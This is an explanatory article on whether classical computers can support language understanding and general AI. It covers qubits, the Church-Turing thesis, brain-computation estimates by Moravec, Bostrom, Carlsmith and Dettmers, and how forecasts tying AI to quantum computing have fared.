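# Whether classical computers are enough for language understanding and general AI, and how forecasts that said no have fared

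## What it means for classical computing to be enough

Classical computing uses bits, units of information that are either 0 or 1. Every ordinary processor, graphics chip and data centre works this way. Since the first electronic computers, researchers have disagreed about whether such machines could ever use human language competently or reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities in one system. Many thought they could, given enough memory and the right programs. Others thought that language or the mind needs something bits cannot supply, and some of them looked to quantum computers for it. A few gave dates for what they expected, so their forecasts can be checked.

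Someone who says classical computers are not enough may mean that no program for thought exists, that such a program would run too slowly, that nobody could build and power a machine to run it, or that the machine would talk without understanding.

### Bits and qubits

A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, is a physical system with two distinguishable states, such as two energy levels of an atom, which physicists write |0⟩ and |1⟩. Unlike a bit, it can be in a superposition of the two, α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β are complex numbers called amplitudes and |α|² + |β|² = 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|².

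Several qubits have one joint state, with an amplitude for every string of 0s and 1s. Three qubits have eight amplitudes, for 000 through 111, and n qubits have 2^n. The qubits are entangled when this joint state cannot be split into a separate state for each qubit.

Measuring n qubits yields a single string of n bits and does not reveal the amplitudes, so a quantum computer does not try 2^n answers at once in any useful sense. A quantum algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel before the measurement, and people know how to do that only for some problems.

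### Turing machines, and machines beyond them

A Turing machine has a tape of squares, a scanner that reads one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. At each step, the current state and the scanned symbol determine whether the machine prints or erases a symbol, moves the tape, or changes state. The British mathematician Alan Turing described it in 1936 as an idealised human clerk calculating by rote, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997). A "universal" Turing machine, the logical model for ordinary digital computers, can imitate any other Turing machine by following a description of it stored on the tape.

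Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church independently arrived at the Church–Turing thesis. Under this thesis, a Turing machine can do any calculation that a person could do with pencil and paper by following a finite list of exact instructions, in finitely many steps and without insight.

Church's thesis is about what a human clerk can compute by following rules, but people often cite it as if it covered every possible machine, or the brain. John Searle, for example, wrote in 1992 that, given the thesis, it follows trivially that a digital computer can simulate the brain's operations. That conclusion doesn't follow without a separate thesis about physics, for instance that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any desired accuracy (see the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry). Whether that is true is an open question.

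Hypercomputation is the hypothetical computing of functions that no Turing machine can compute. The best-known such function takes a number n and returns 1 if the nth Turing machine eventually stops, and 0 if it runs forever. An accelerating Turing machine would be able to compute it. This machine does its first step in one moment, its second in half a moment, its third in a quarter, and so on, so it completes infinitely many steps in two moments. To find the answer for machine n, it writes 0 on a chosen square and starts simulating machine n. If machine n stops, it goes back and changes the 0 to 1. After two moments, the square holds the right answer. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, but the example shows that logic alone does not rule out hypercomputation, so any prohibition has to come from physics.

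A classical computer can simulate a quantum computer by keeping a list of its amplitudes and updating the list at each step. Using qubits instead of bits can therefore change how long a calculation takes, but not which functions can be computed, so a quantum computer is not a hypercomputer.

### The price of simulating qubits

But the list doubles in length with every added qubit. A computer normally stores each amplitude, a complex number, as two 8-byte numbers, so N qubits need 16 × 2^N bytes. To simulate an operation on a single qubit (a "gate"), the computer groups all the amplitudes into pairs and multiplies each pair by a 2×2 matrix, so the work per gate also doubles with each added qubit.

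| Qubits | Amplitudes | Memory at 16 bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | 16 GiB |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 16 TiB |
| 50 | about 1.1 quadrillion | 16,384 TiB |
| 51 | about 2.3 quadrillion | 32,768 TiB |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10^30 | about 1.8 × 10^19 TiB |

(A GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte, and a TiB is 1,024 GiB.)

A good laptop can simulate 30 qubits. De Raedt, Kraus and colleagues (2025) ran the first full simulation of a general 50-qubit machine, described in *Universal Quantum Simulation of 50 Qubits on Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer*. The previous record was 48 qubits. They used 16,384 processors of JUPITER, a supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, but had only 2,048 TiB of memory available, an eighth of what the simulation required. To make it fit, they compressed each amplitude into 2 bytes, which reduces precision somewhat and adds computing time.

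All this applies to circuits (sequences of gates) with no helpful structure, but many circuits have some. *Unifying and Extending Strong Simulation of Quantum Circuits* (2026) explains that classical methods run in polynomial time, meaning time that grows only as a fixed power of the circuit's size, on circuits that use only a restricted set of gates called Clifford gates and on circuits whose wiring diagram is close to a tree. Using structure can make a large difference. When running Shor's algorithm, a quantum method for factoring whole numbers, the Jülich group's general simulator factored numbers as large as 65,531, while software written specifically for that algorithm factored 549,755,813,701.

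As far as anyone knows, simulating quantum circuits on a classical computer is exponentially slower in general. Computing a general circuit's exact output probabilities is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logic puzzle, and researchers believe no polynomial-time method can do that. But a quantum computer only produces samples from those probabilities, and nobody has proved that a classical computer must be exponentially slower at producing equally good samples.

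The indirect evidence depends on the task. *The power of quantum circuits in sampling* (2025) compares quantum and classical circuits that can both consult an imaginary table of random bits. It shows that small quantum circuits can generate random outputs in proportions that classical circuits cannot even roughly match unless they are exponentially large or close to it. For yes-or-no questions about random bits, a proof from November 2026 rules out any more-than-polynomial quantum advantage on most inputs, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed the conjecture in 2009. The proof does not apply to factoring or the simulation of chemistry.

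### Four questions

The first question is computability, or whether any program, however slow, could do what a human mind does. Those who answer no, such as the physicist Roger Penrose, hold that the mind does something no Turing machine can do. The evidence comes from logic and physics. If thought is uncomputable, a quantum computer would not help, because it can only speed up computations that a Turing machine could already do.

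Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, considered an objection to machine intelligence based on theorems such as Kurt Gödel's, which show that any given machine must fail on some questions. He replied that nobody had shown the human intellect to be free of such limits, and that one machine may answer a question that another cannot. If a classical machine does a task, the task is computable, but if today's machines all fail at it, that doesn't show it is uncomputable, because perhaps nobody has written the right program yet.

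A program can solve a problem in principle but take too long to be useful. A computer could play perfect chess by searching every line of play, but no computer will ever finish that search. Complexity theory studies what can be computed in feasible time by analyzing how the number of steps grows with the size of the input. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Aaronson argues at length that philosophers should consider how long a computation takes as well as whether it is possible, though he claims only that running times clarify the old philosophical puzzles, not that they dissolve them.

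The serious form of the claim that AI needs quantum computers requires that some task essential to intelligence can be done quickly by quantum computers but not by classical computers using any method. Evidence for or against this can come from algorithms, proofs of hardness and running systems. In *Quantum computing and artificial intelligence*, a 2025 survey updated in December 2026, Acampora, Ambainis and colleagues consider it an open question whether quantum computers can beat classical ones on specific machine-learning problems. They think a significant advantage would probably require large error-corrected quantum computers, which do not exist yet.

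Claims that a problem is hard for computers should be treated with some caution, because many rest on unproved assumptions. For years researchers derived limits on algorithms from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that a standard family of logic puzzles takes exponential time in the worst case. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with an AI-generated algorithm. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that this lowered his confidence in P≠NP from 97% to 95%. P≠NP is the unproved conjecture that some puzzles with quickly checkable answers cannot be solved quickly. A proof of a related algebraic conjecture then raised his confidence to 96%.

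Yet the new algorithm changes nothing in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that could fit in a computer. Theorems about growth rates can therefore be a poor guide to what a machine of a given size will do. A machine also would not have to overcome worst-case limits to match a person, since nobody solves every large logic puzzle quickly.

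Classical computing also has to be enough in practice, which means someone must be able to build the hardware and pay for the electricity. This is an engineering question, and the evidence is about chips, memory, energy and money. Turing made a rough estimate of the requirements in 1950. Published guesses for the brain's storage ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. He favoured the low end, and said he would be surprised if holding a conversation took more than 10^9. He thought 10^7 was feasible with the techniques of the day. Speed worried him less, since parts of the machines already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He expected programming to be the bottleneck, because at his own rate of a thousand digits a day, the job would take about sixty people fifty years. He therefore proposed building a simple "child machine" and teaching it.

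Understanding differs from the other criteria because a machine could do everything asked of it and we still might not know whether it understands. Searle grants that a computer could simulate the brain but denies that running the simulation would be enough for understanding, so no benchmark score refutes him. The debate depends on arguments about what understanding is and whether it requires consciousness. Engineers mostly avoid the question. When they speak of natural language understanding (NLU), they mean the ability to use and respond to ordinary language competently, which tests can measure.

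### Why quantum matter is not enough for quantum computing

Everything consists of quantum matter, including the transistors in a phone, which depend on the quantum physics of semiconductors, but the phone still computes with bits. So the brain's being made of quantum matter doesn't show that it computes in a quantum way or that a classical machine cannot match it, as a popular argument claims. In a quantum computer, the information itself is in superposed and entangled states, and the result depends on how their amplitudes combine. These states are fragile because a quantum system loses superposition and entanglement when it interacts with its surroundings, a process called decoherence, and such interactions are frequent in warm, wet tissue.

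Anyone who argues from the brain's physics that AI needs quantum hardware would have to show three things, each with its own evidence: that the brain protects quantum states for long enough to matter, that it computes with them, and that no classical method can reach the same ability with a practical amount of computation.

Turing dealt with a similar inference when people attached importance to the fact that computers and nervous systems are both electrical. He pointed to Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century design for an entirely mechanical computer. It was universal in the same sense as electronic computers, so electricity could not matter in theory.

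Turing also considered the objection that the nervous system varies continuously while a digital machine moves in jumps. He compared a digital computer with a differential analyser, a continuous calculating machine. The computer could not predict exactly what the analyser would give for π, but it could choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and a questioner would struggle to tell the two machines apart. This reply covers only behaviour and does not prove that a Turing machine can follow every continuous physical process.

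### Language as the test, and the first dated forecast

Language became the test case largely through Turing's 1950 paper. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and the test is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Turing later restated the game with a man in the woman's part, so that the machine has to pass for a human being, which is roughly what people now mean by the Turing test.

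Typed conversation suited Turing because it hides everything about a body but can cover almost any subject. His sample questions ask for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a chess move, and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness takes about thirty seconds over the sum and answers 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. Turing later says that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, since its accuracy would otherwise give it away.

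Turing admitted only digital computers to the imitation game. He argued that they are universal, so "considerations of speed apart" there is no need to design a new machine for each new process. He predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning.

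That forecast includes a date, a machine size and a pass mark, while many later ones lack at least one of these. The modern equivalent is the AGI timeline, a forecast of when AGI will arrive, usually given as a probability distribution over years. For example, a forecaster might put 10 per cent on arrival by one year and 50 per cent by a later one. Forecasters define AGI differently, so two timelines with the same median year can be predictions of different things. They also assume different hardware. Someone who believes that AGI needs quantum computers cannot expect it before useful quantum computers exist, and every delay in building those moves the whole distribution later.

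## The case that ordinary computers are enough

Turing expected programming to be the bottleneck, and five years later the founders of AI as a field thought so too. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) conjectured that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They allowed that the computers of 1955 might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions. Still, they wrote that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity" but the inability to write programs that made full use of the machines they had.

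The 1955 Dartmouth proposal listed language second among its problems. It speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words by rules of reasoning and conjecture. Forming a generalisation would then mean admitting a new word, along with rules about which sentences imply which others. The proposal conceded that nobody had formulated this idea very precisely or worked out examples.

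John McCarthy's student Hans Moravec recalls that in the early 1970s McCarthy still thought existing computers were sufficient for human-level AI, and joked that the field only needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. But in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) also recalls that when he worked on robot vision at the time, the laboratory's mainframe was far too slow for even simple stereo vision. Both men thought a classical computer could think, though they disagreed by a factor of a million or more about how many operations per second it would need.

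### Replacing a brain neuron by neuron

The Dartmouth group gave no argument for their conjecture, but a well-known argument for a similar claim starts from the brain. Neurons receive signals from other neurons at junctions called synapses. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a brief electrical spike, which can pass a signal to the next cells.

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers imagines gradually replacing a brain's neurons with chips, starting with a single neuron. Tiny converters turn the incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, the chip computes what the neuron would have done, and other converters turn the result back into electrical and chemical signals. If the chip responds to every input as the neuron would have, the rest of the brain carries on as before. A second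 chip then replaces a neighbouring neuron. The two chips can communicate digitally, so they don't need converters between them. The replacement continues until no neurons are left and the only remaining converters connect the system to the body. Its behaviour has not changed at any stage, so it talks just as the original person did.

Chalmers uses the story to argue that the silicon system would also be conscious, which is a harder claim than that it would be competent in language. Competence requires only that the system's behaviour stay the same. The chips compute with bits, so the finished system is a network of small digital computers, and one universal machine with enough speed and memory could perform all their computations.

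The weak point is the chip, because Chalmers stipulates that it has the right input/output function without showing that anyone could make one. Mogensen's *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* points out that Chalmers's principle is compatible with laws of nature under which only neurons, other brain cells and similar materials could have the organisation that consciousness requires. The principle would then be true, but nobody could carry out the replacement. To block the argument for language, a critic would need the more specific claim that some step in neural signalling affects what people say and that no digital chip can reproduce it fast enough. Pointing to other cell types does not block the argument, because Chalmers leaves aside whether glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, do anything important and says that chips would replace them too if they do.

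Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, later set out a related argument in premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate it, meaning to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate behaviour.
3. If people emulate it, there will be AI of at least human level.

It follows that such AI will arrive before long (he suggests "within centuries") unless something like a disaster or a deliberate ban prevents it. He supports the second premise partly by claiming that a simulation can follow microphysical processes arbitrarily closely. Whether a Turing machine can do this is an open question about physics, and people often confuse the claim that it can with Church's thesis.

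Chalmers rejects Penrose's view that the mind uses quantum processes no algorithm can capture, but he argues that AI would be possible even if Penrose were right. If the brain is a physical system that exploits such processes, engineers could build an artificial system that exploits them too. Chalmers could then keep his conclusion that there will be AI, but he would have to give up the claim that a classical computer could run it. Showing that ordinary computers can think still requires the premise that bits can reproduce what neurons do, at a practical speed on hardware people can build.

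### Counting the brain's operations

Researchers have tried to estimate that speed by expressing the brain's work in computer operations. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina because it is well-understood nervous tissue and robot-vision programs do a similar job.

The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each carries a signal about edges or motion in one patch of the image. Moravec estimated that the retina processes about ten of these million-point images per second. A robot-vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion instructions per second, which is 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so Moravec multiplied by 100,000 and got 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per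 second.

That works out at only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he admitted was probably too few to simulate a real one. He was assuming efficient programs that reproduce what groups of a thousand neurons do together. He checked his estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It played chess at a speed equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply that fraction of his brainpower to chess. But he had no separate measurement of the fraction, so the check adds little support for his estimate.

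His estimate had also risen over time. In the 1970s, he compared switching operations in brains and circuits and got 10^12 operations per second. In the 1980s, he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10^13. In the 1990s, he scaled by volume instead, because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones, and this raised the estimate to 10^14.

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, estimated the brain's processing power by counting signals directly. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second at each synapse and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he gave as 10^17 operations per second. He treated this as a rough upper limit because the brain seems to contain a lot of redundancy, and used Moravec's 10^14 as the lower limit.

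The most thorough attempt is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, consulted more than thirty experts. He measured computing power in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition, on numbers with a decimal point.

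Carlsmith's main estimate begins with synapses. The brain has around 10^11 neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, which gives 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. He then needs the average rate at which spikes reach each synapse. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but according to one study he cites, an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. He settles on an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second.

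The last factor is the arithmetic for each spike. In the simplest model, a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, the synapse's "weight", which takes a computer one addition. Real synapses are more complicated in ways such as having an effect that rises and decays over time, and one researcher allows 40 FLOP for that. Carlsmith uses 100 FLOP as his high figure, to leave some room for anything else he has missed.

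| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 |
| Spikes through all synapses per second | 10^13 | 10^15 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10^13 | 10^17 |

Bostrom's signalling rate of 100 per second is at least a hundred times Carlsmith's. Bostrom's product would fall to 2.5 × 10^15 if the rate were 1 per second and his other numbers stayed the same.

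The table leaves out the computation that determines when each neuron fires. There are far fewer neurons than synapses, but a simulation may have to update each neuron a thousand times a second or more, even when it receives no input. A simple standard model of a neuron takes 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s, or around 10^15 for 10^11 neurons. The more realistic Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the membrane, takes about a million FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^17 for the whole brain. Both totals fall within Carlsmith's range. But some recent neural networks that predict the firing of a single cell use 10^7 to 10^10 FLOP/s, and at that rate the whole brain would need 10^18 to 10^21.

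Carlsmith also considered physical limits. By Landauer's principle, erasing a bit of information uses a minimum amount of energy, so the brain's 20 watts can power at most about 10^22 irreversible operations per second. Overall, he thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance with the right software, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed.

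Carlsmith compares the problem to working out how many bricks a bridge needs when the only example is an old bridge. Counting the old bridge's bricks can show that 100,000 are enough, but not whether a better design would use far fewer.

### From a brain estimate to a date

To turn such a figure into a forecast, take the speed of today's computers and assume that it keeps doubling at a steady rate. The wait is then

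years = doubling time × log₂(speed needed ÷ speed now).

In December 1997, the fastest supercomputer did 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. Moravec's figure of 10^14 is 67 times that, or about six doublings. Bostrom considered doubling times of 12 and 18 months, and estimated that supercomputers would reach Moravec's figure in 2004 or 2008, respectively. His own figure of 10^17 is about sixteen doublings away, and he estimated 2015 or 2024 for it. His dates are up to two years later than the doubling times imply. He allowed up to another decade for AI researchers to get access to such machines.

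If the brain needs ten times as much computing as estimated, computers would reach that level only 3.3 doublings later, or three to five years. This explains how people could take the method seriously with such rough inputs. But the doubling has to continue, and Bostrom himself doubted that the trend had much predictive power beyond about 2012, which is before either of his dates for the higher figure.

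Moravec thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. Supercomputers in 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of his target for computing power, but he thought nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available. From the falling price of computing, he expected $1,000 brains in the 2020s, with 100 million MIPS in home computers before 2030. He expected the machines themselves to take longer, and in *Rise of the Robots* he forecast that robots with that much computing power would start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

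The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the same method. Dettmers (2015) reports that Kurzweil predicted brain-like computing power for 2020 and the first AI of human level or better for 2030.

The hardware forecasts did well. In October 2005, Bostrom added a postscript to his paper noting that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, exceeding Moravec's figure within the predicted window. By 2020, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku had reached about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, exceeding Bostrom's upper figure, also on time. A chip that did about 10^14 FLOP/s cost roughly $10,000 that year, ten times Moravec's target price but a decade before his deadline.

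For the software, Bostrom had made what he called a "wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's learning methods by 2012. In March 2008, he reported no major breakthrough in general AI and explained that he had only meant to outline the case for superintelligence by 2033. He put the probability of superintelligence by that date below 50 per cent.

### Objections to the method

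The most obvious objection is that the estimates differ widely. Those in Carlsmith's survey run from about 10^12 operations per second to 10^43, and the highest is for a simulation that follows the random behaviour of individual molecules. Dettmers's figure, 10^21, is ten thousand times the top of Carlsmith's main range. Participants at a workshop on brain emulation discussed how much detail a simulation would need, and the consensus was between 10^18 and 10^25. Many of the lower figures come from the same multiplication with different firing rates, so their rough agreement is weak evidence.

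Carlsmith responds to the very high figures by arguing that a process inside a cell can affect what a person does only by changing the signals the cell sends, so a model that reproduces those signals can leave out most of the chemistry. This seems right in principle, but it doesn't show how much chemistry can be left out, and neuroscientists don't know either. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet Carlsmith reported in 2020 that nobody had built a simulation that behaves like the worm across a wide range of contexts. This is a reason to doubt confident estimates, whether high or low. But it is poor evidence that ordinary computers are too weak, because 302 neurons would be a small load even if each one took a lot of computation to model. The simulation is missing because researchers don't know enough about what the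 neurons do.

A fast enough computer also needs the right program. In 2010, Chalmers thought that software was the biggest bottleneck, and that hardware trends were therefore a poor guide to when human-level AI would arrive. He said he would be surprised to see it within three decades, but he put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at more than half.

Moravec argued that thirty years of disappointing AI programs showed little about what good programs could do on better hardware. Computers in general became about a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS, because funding fell and researchers moved to cheaper machines. On his scale, that is roughly the power of an insect's brain. Once researchers had faster machines in the 1990s, programs began to read text and recognise speech. Dettmers similarly argues that sound deep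 learning ideas from the 1990s became practical only when graphics chips made them fast enough.

Bostrom also argued that the missing program might be fairly short. When researchers rerouted visual signals to the part of a newborn ferret's brain that normally handles hearing, that part became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. If the same tissue can learn such different jobs, the brain may rely on a few general learning rules, and programmers would need to find those rules rather than write every skill by hand. These replies make it reasonable to expect software to follow hardware, but they don't establish how soon. Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's figure in 2005, but it did not bring human-level AI.

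Training also takes computation, which the early forecasts mostly left out. Brain estimates give the speed needed to run a finished mind, but a machine that learns must first be trained by running it many times. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that used about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture but had taken about 10^19 to train, a billion times more. Moravec noted in 1998 that a factory could train a system once on a supercomputer and copy the result into any number of cheap robots. Copying spreads the cost, but somebody still has to pay for the first training run, so forecasters should ask when that becomes affordable. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra built a forecasting model around this question, using his estimates as an input.

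Training also changes the objection about software because, as Carlsmith notes, it turns computing power and data into programs that nobody would otherwise know how to write. If that works for general intelligence, developers can get part of the missing program by buying more hardware. How much they can get this way depends on which abilities training produces, and Carlsmith takes no position on that.

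Besides speed, a computer needs enough memory and must move data fast enough to keep its processors busy. Carlsmith assumes it can do both. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synaptic weights in a large brain simulation, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

These estimates all count classical operations, so they can't settle whether the brain is a quantum computer. Bostrom thought it implausible that quantum effects play a role in high-level thought, and assumed for the rest of his paper that they don't. Carlsmith considered only non-quantum computers. Moravec expected quantum computers to be important eventually, but thought humanlike robots would probably arrive without them.

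People who hold this view can still be enthusiastic about quantum AI. The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote in *Toward a Useful General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), a mailing-list discussion, that digital computers could support AGI beyond the human level, though quantum computing would probably allow even smarter machines. He suggested that the first such digital systems might make the breakthroughs in quantum AI themselves.

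## Forecasts that tied AI to quantum computers

Like Goertzel, most people who connected AI with quantum computers before 2020 said only that quantum computers would help. The claim that AI needs them is much stronger, because a forecaster then has to predict two technologies instead of one.

### Forecasts up to 2013

In March 2009, Goertzel and two colleagues surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI) in Washington, DC. They asked, among other things, whether AGI would need quantum computing or hypercomputing. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), a summary for *h+ Magazine*, mentions the question but does not report the answers.

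A yes would also have been ambiguous, because the question covered both quantum computers and hypercomputers. In *General Intelligence and Hypercomputation*, a paper for the same conference, Bringsjord (2009) argued that human minds hypercompute and pointed out that standard quantum computers do not. Anyone who agreed would have had to answer yes for hypercomputers and no for quantum computers.

The answers about timing are clearer. AI Impacts, which collects AI forecasts, reports in *AGI-09 Survey* that the median dates for a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of AI passing a Turing test were 2020, 2040 and 2075. When some participants asked which version of the test to assume, the surveyors encouraged them to assume an hour of conversation, because a chatbot might use tricks to pass a five-minute test. AI Impacts warns that people who attend a conference on AGI are probably more optimistic about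 it than other experts.

In a 2011 survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, one respondent named a 1,024-qubit quantum computer that researchers could afford among the milestones after which they expected human-level AI within five years. But the respondent also listed conventional computers delivering an exaflop (10^18 FLOP/s) per dollar and an AI with the intelligence of a toddler, so the quantum computer looks more like a sign of progress than a requirement.

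Google opened its Quantum Artificial Intelligence Lab in May 2013, with a machine from the Canadian company D-Wave. In *Launching the Quantum Artificial Intelligence Lab* (2013), Hartmut Neven, then a director of engineering at Google, wrote that quantum computing "may help" with machine learning. He compared training a model to looking for the lowest point in a landscape of hills and valleys. Gradient descent, the usual classical method, starts at some point and keeps moving downhill, so it can get stuck in a valley that isn't the lowest. A quantum computer has some chance of tunnelling through the ridge to a lower valley.

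Neven said that classical computers "aren't well suited" to such problems, but also that the best results came from mixing quantum and classical computing. He gave no date and did not say that AI was impossible without quantum hardware. He argued that machine learning is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem whose answers a computer can check quickly. But NP-hardness describes the worst case, and most researchers doubt that quantum computers can solve NP-hard problems quickly either. The argument also holds only if a fairly good solution is not enough. Developers have since trained large language models with variants of gradient descent, so in practice a fairly good solution is often enough.

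Three months later, Geordie Rose, a founder of D-Wave and its chief technology officer, predicted that quantum computers would help people create AI by 2029, according to *Geordie Rose*, the page for a two-hour interview (Danaylov, 2013). Rose had quantum computers to sell, but the bigger problem with his forecast is that almost any contribution would count as help. If AI arrives by 2029 on classical chips alone, he will have been wrong about the role of quantum computers even though his date was right.

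Also in 2013, a contributor to LessWrong, a web forum with a long-standing interest in AI, started a discussion called *Who thinks quantum computing will be necessary for AI?* He was writing an article about automation and didn't believe the claim, which he had heard only from "interested amateurs", never from an academic. One commenter replied that quantum computing would be necessary only if the brain exploits a quantum effect, or if some algorithm is so much faster on a quantum computer that AI would be impossible without it. The contributor knew of no such effect or algorithm. The best case he could make was that emulating a brain might require simulating its chemistry exactly, which takes exponentially more computation on a classical computer as the number of atoms grows. He expected approximations to be good enough.

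Commenters named one believer, the philosopher David Pearce, who joined the discussion. He holds that digital computers cannot bind separate perceptions into one conscious experience, and so will never efficiently do complex real-world tasks that depend on such binding. As a test, he predicted that experimenters who could observe the nervous system at timescales below a trillionth of a second would find organised quantum states where his critics expect noise. He said a working simulation of the roundworm *C. elegans* would not count against him, because the worm has no unified mind and a classical model can reproduce it. Pearce claims that quantum computing is necessary mainly for consciousness, and he gave no date by which anyone would have it.

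### How Dettmers counted the brain's operations

Tim Dettmers, a deep learning researcher, later made the strong claim and put a date on it. His argument began in July 2015 with a long blog post, *The Brain vs Deep Learning*, which argued that Kurzweil's date of 2030 for human-level AI was much too early. Kurzweil had estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying neurons, synapses and firing rates. Dettmers objected that this treats each neuron as a simple switch, while neuroscientists had since found that a lot of computation happens inside it. Quantum computers play no part in the post.

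Most of a neuron's synapses are on its dendrites, the branching fibres that receive signals from other cells. Dendrites can produce electrical spikes, but researchers didn't have good enough techniques to show that these spikes matter for processing information until 2013. In the visual system, for instance, the spikes depend on an object's orientation. A dendrite therefore partly processes its inputs before the cell body receives them.

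Dettmers concluded that a single neuron resembles a small convolutional network, which recognises images by sliding small filters across them. The neurotransmitter that arrives at a synapse and the receptors there together act as a weight. The dendrites filter the weighted signals across their branches and over the last few moments. The cell body combines the results, and whether the neuron then fires depends partly on chance. He likened this random firing to dropout, in which developers randomly switch off parts of a network during training so that it doesn't rely too much on any one of them.

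To count operations, he needed the sizes of these filters. For the time dimension he used psychology. People take about 80 to 200 milliseconds to recognise an object reliably, which is 2.4 to 6 frames of ordinary video, so he settled on five time steps. His estimate for the whole brain is the product of these factors:

| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Neurons | 8.6 × 10^10 |
| Rate per second | 200 |
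| Synapses per neuron × time steps | 10,000 × 5 |
| Branches per dendrite × dendrites × time steps | 5 × 50 × 5 |
| Total FLOP/s | 1.075 × 10^21 |

He called this a lower bound. It leaves out learning, the brain's non-neuronal cells, and the proteins and genes through which a neuron adjusts its behaviour over minutes or hours. He thought all of these were important, but too complicated or poorly understood to quantify.

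The table implies 860 trillion synapses, but elsewhere in the post he puts the adult brain's total at about 10 trillion, which would make his estimate 86 times smaller. About half of the estimate also comes from the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, though only one neuron in 860 is a Purkinje cell. His figures for these roughly 100 million cells, including 100,000 synapses and 1,000 dendrites each, multiply out to 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

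He then had to choose a measure of how fast existing computers were. Supercomputer rankings use the LINPACK benchmark, which measures arithmetic speed. Dettmers preferred a newer one, HPCG, because it also tests how quickly a machine moves data, and moving data had become slower than computing with it. On HPCG, Tianhe-2, the Chinese machine then at the top of the rankings, reached 0.58 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Reaching 10^21 FLOP/s would take about 21 doublings.

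If speed doubled about once a year, supercomputers would reach his figure in 2037. If it doubled every 1.8 years, the average of the previous sixty years, they would reach it in 2053, and if it doubled every three years, in 2078. He leaned towards the slowest rate because the speed of the connections between computers was doubling only every three years. He concluded that dates after 2080 were more realistic and that a "singularity", meaning runaway progress driven by superhuman AI, was unlikely this century. He told one reader that AGI would take at least a hundred years.

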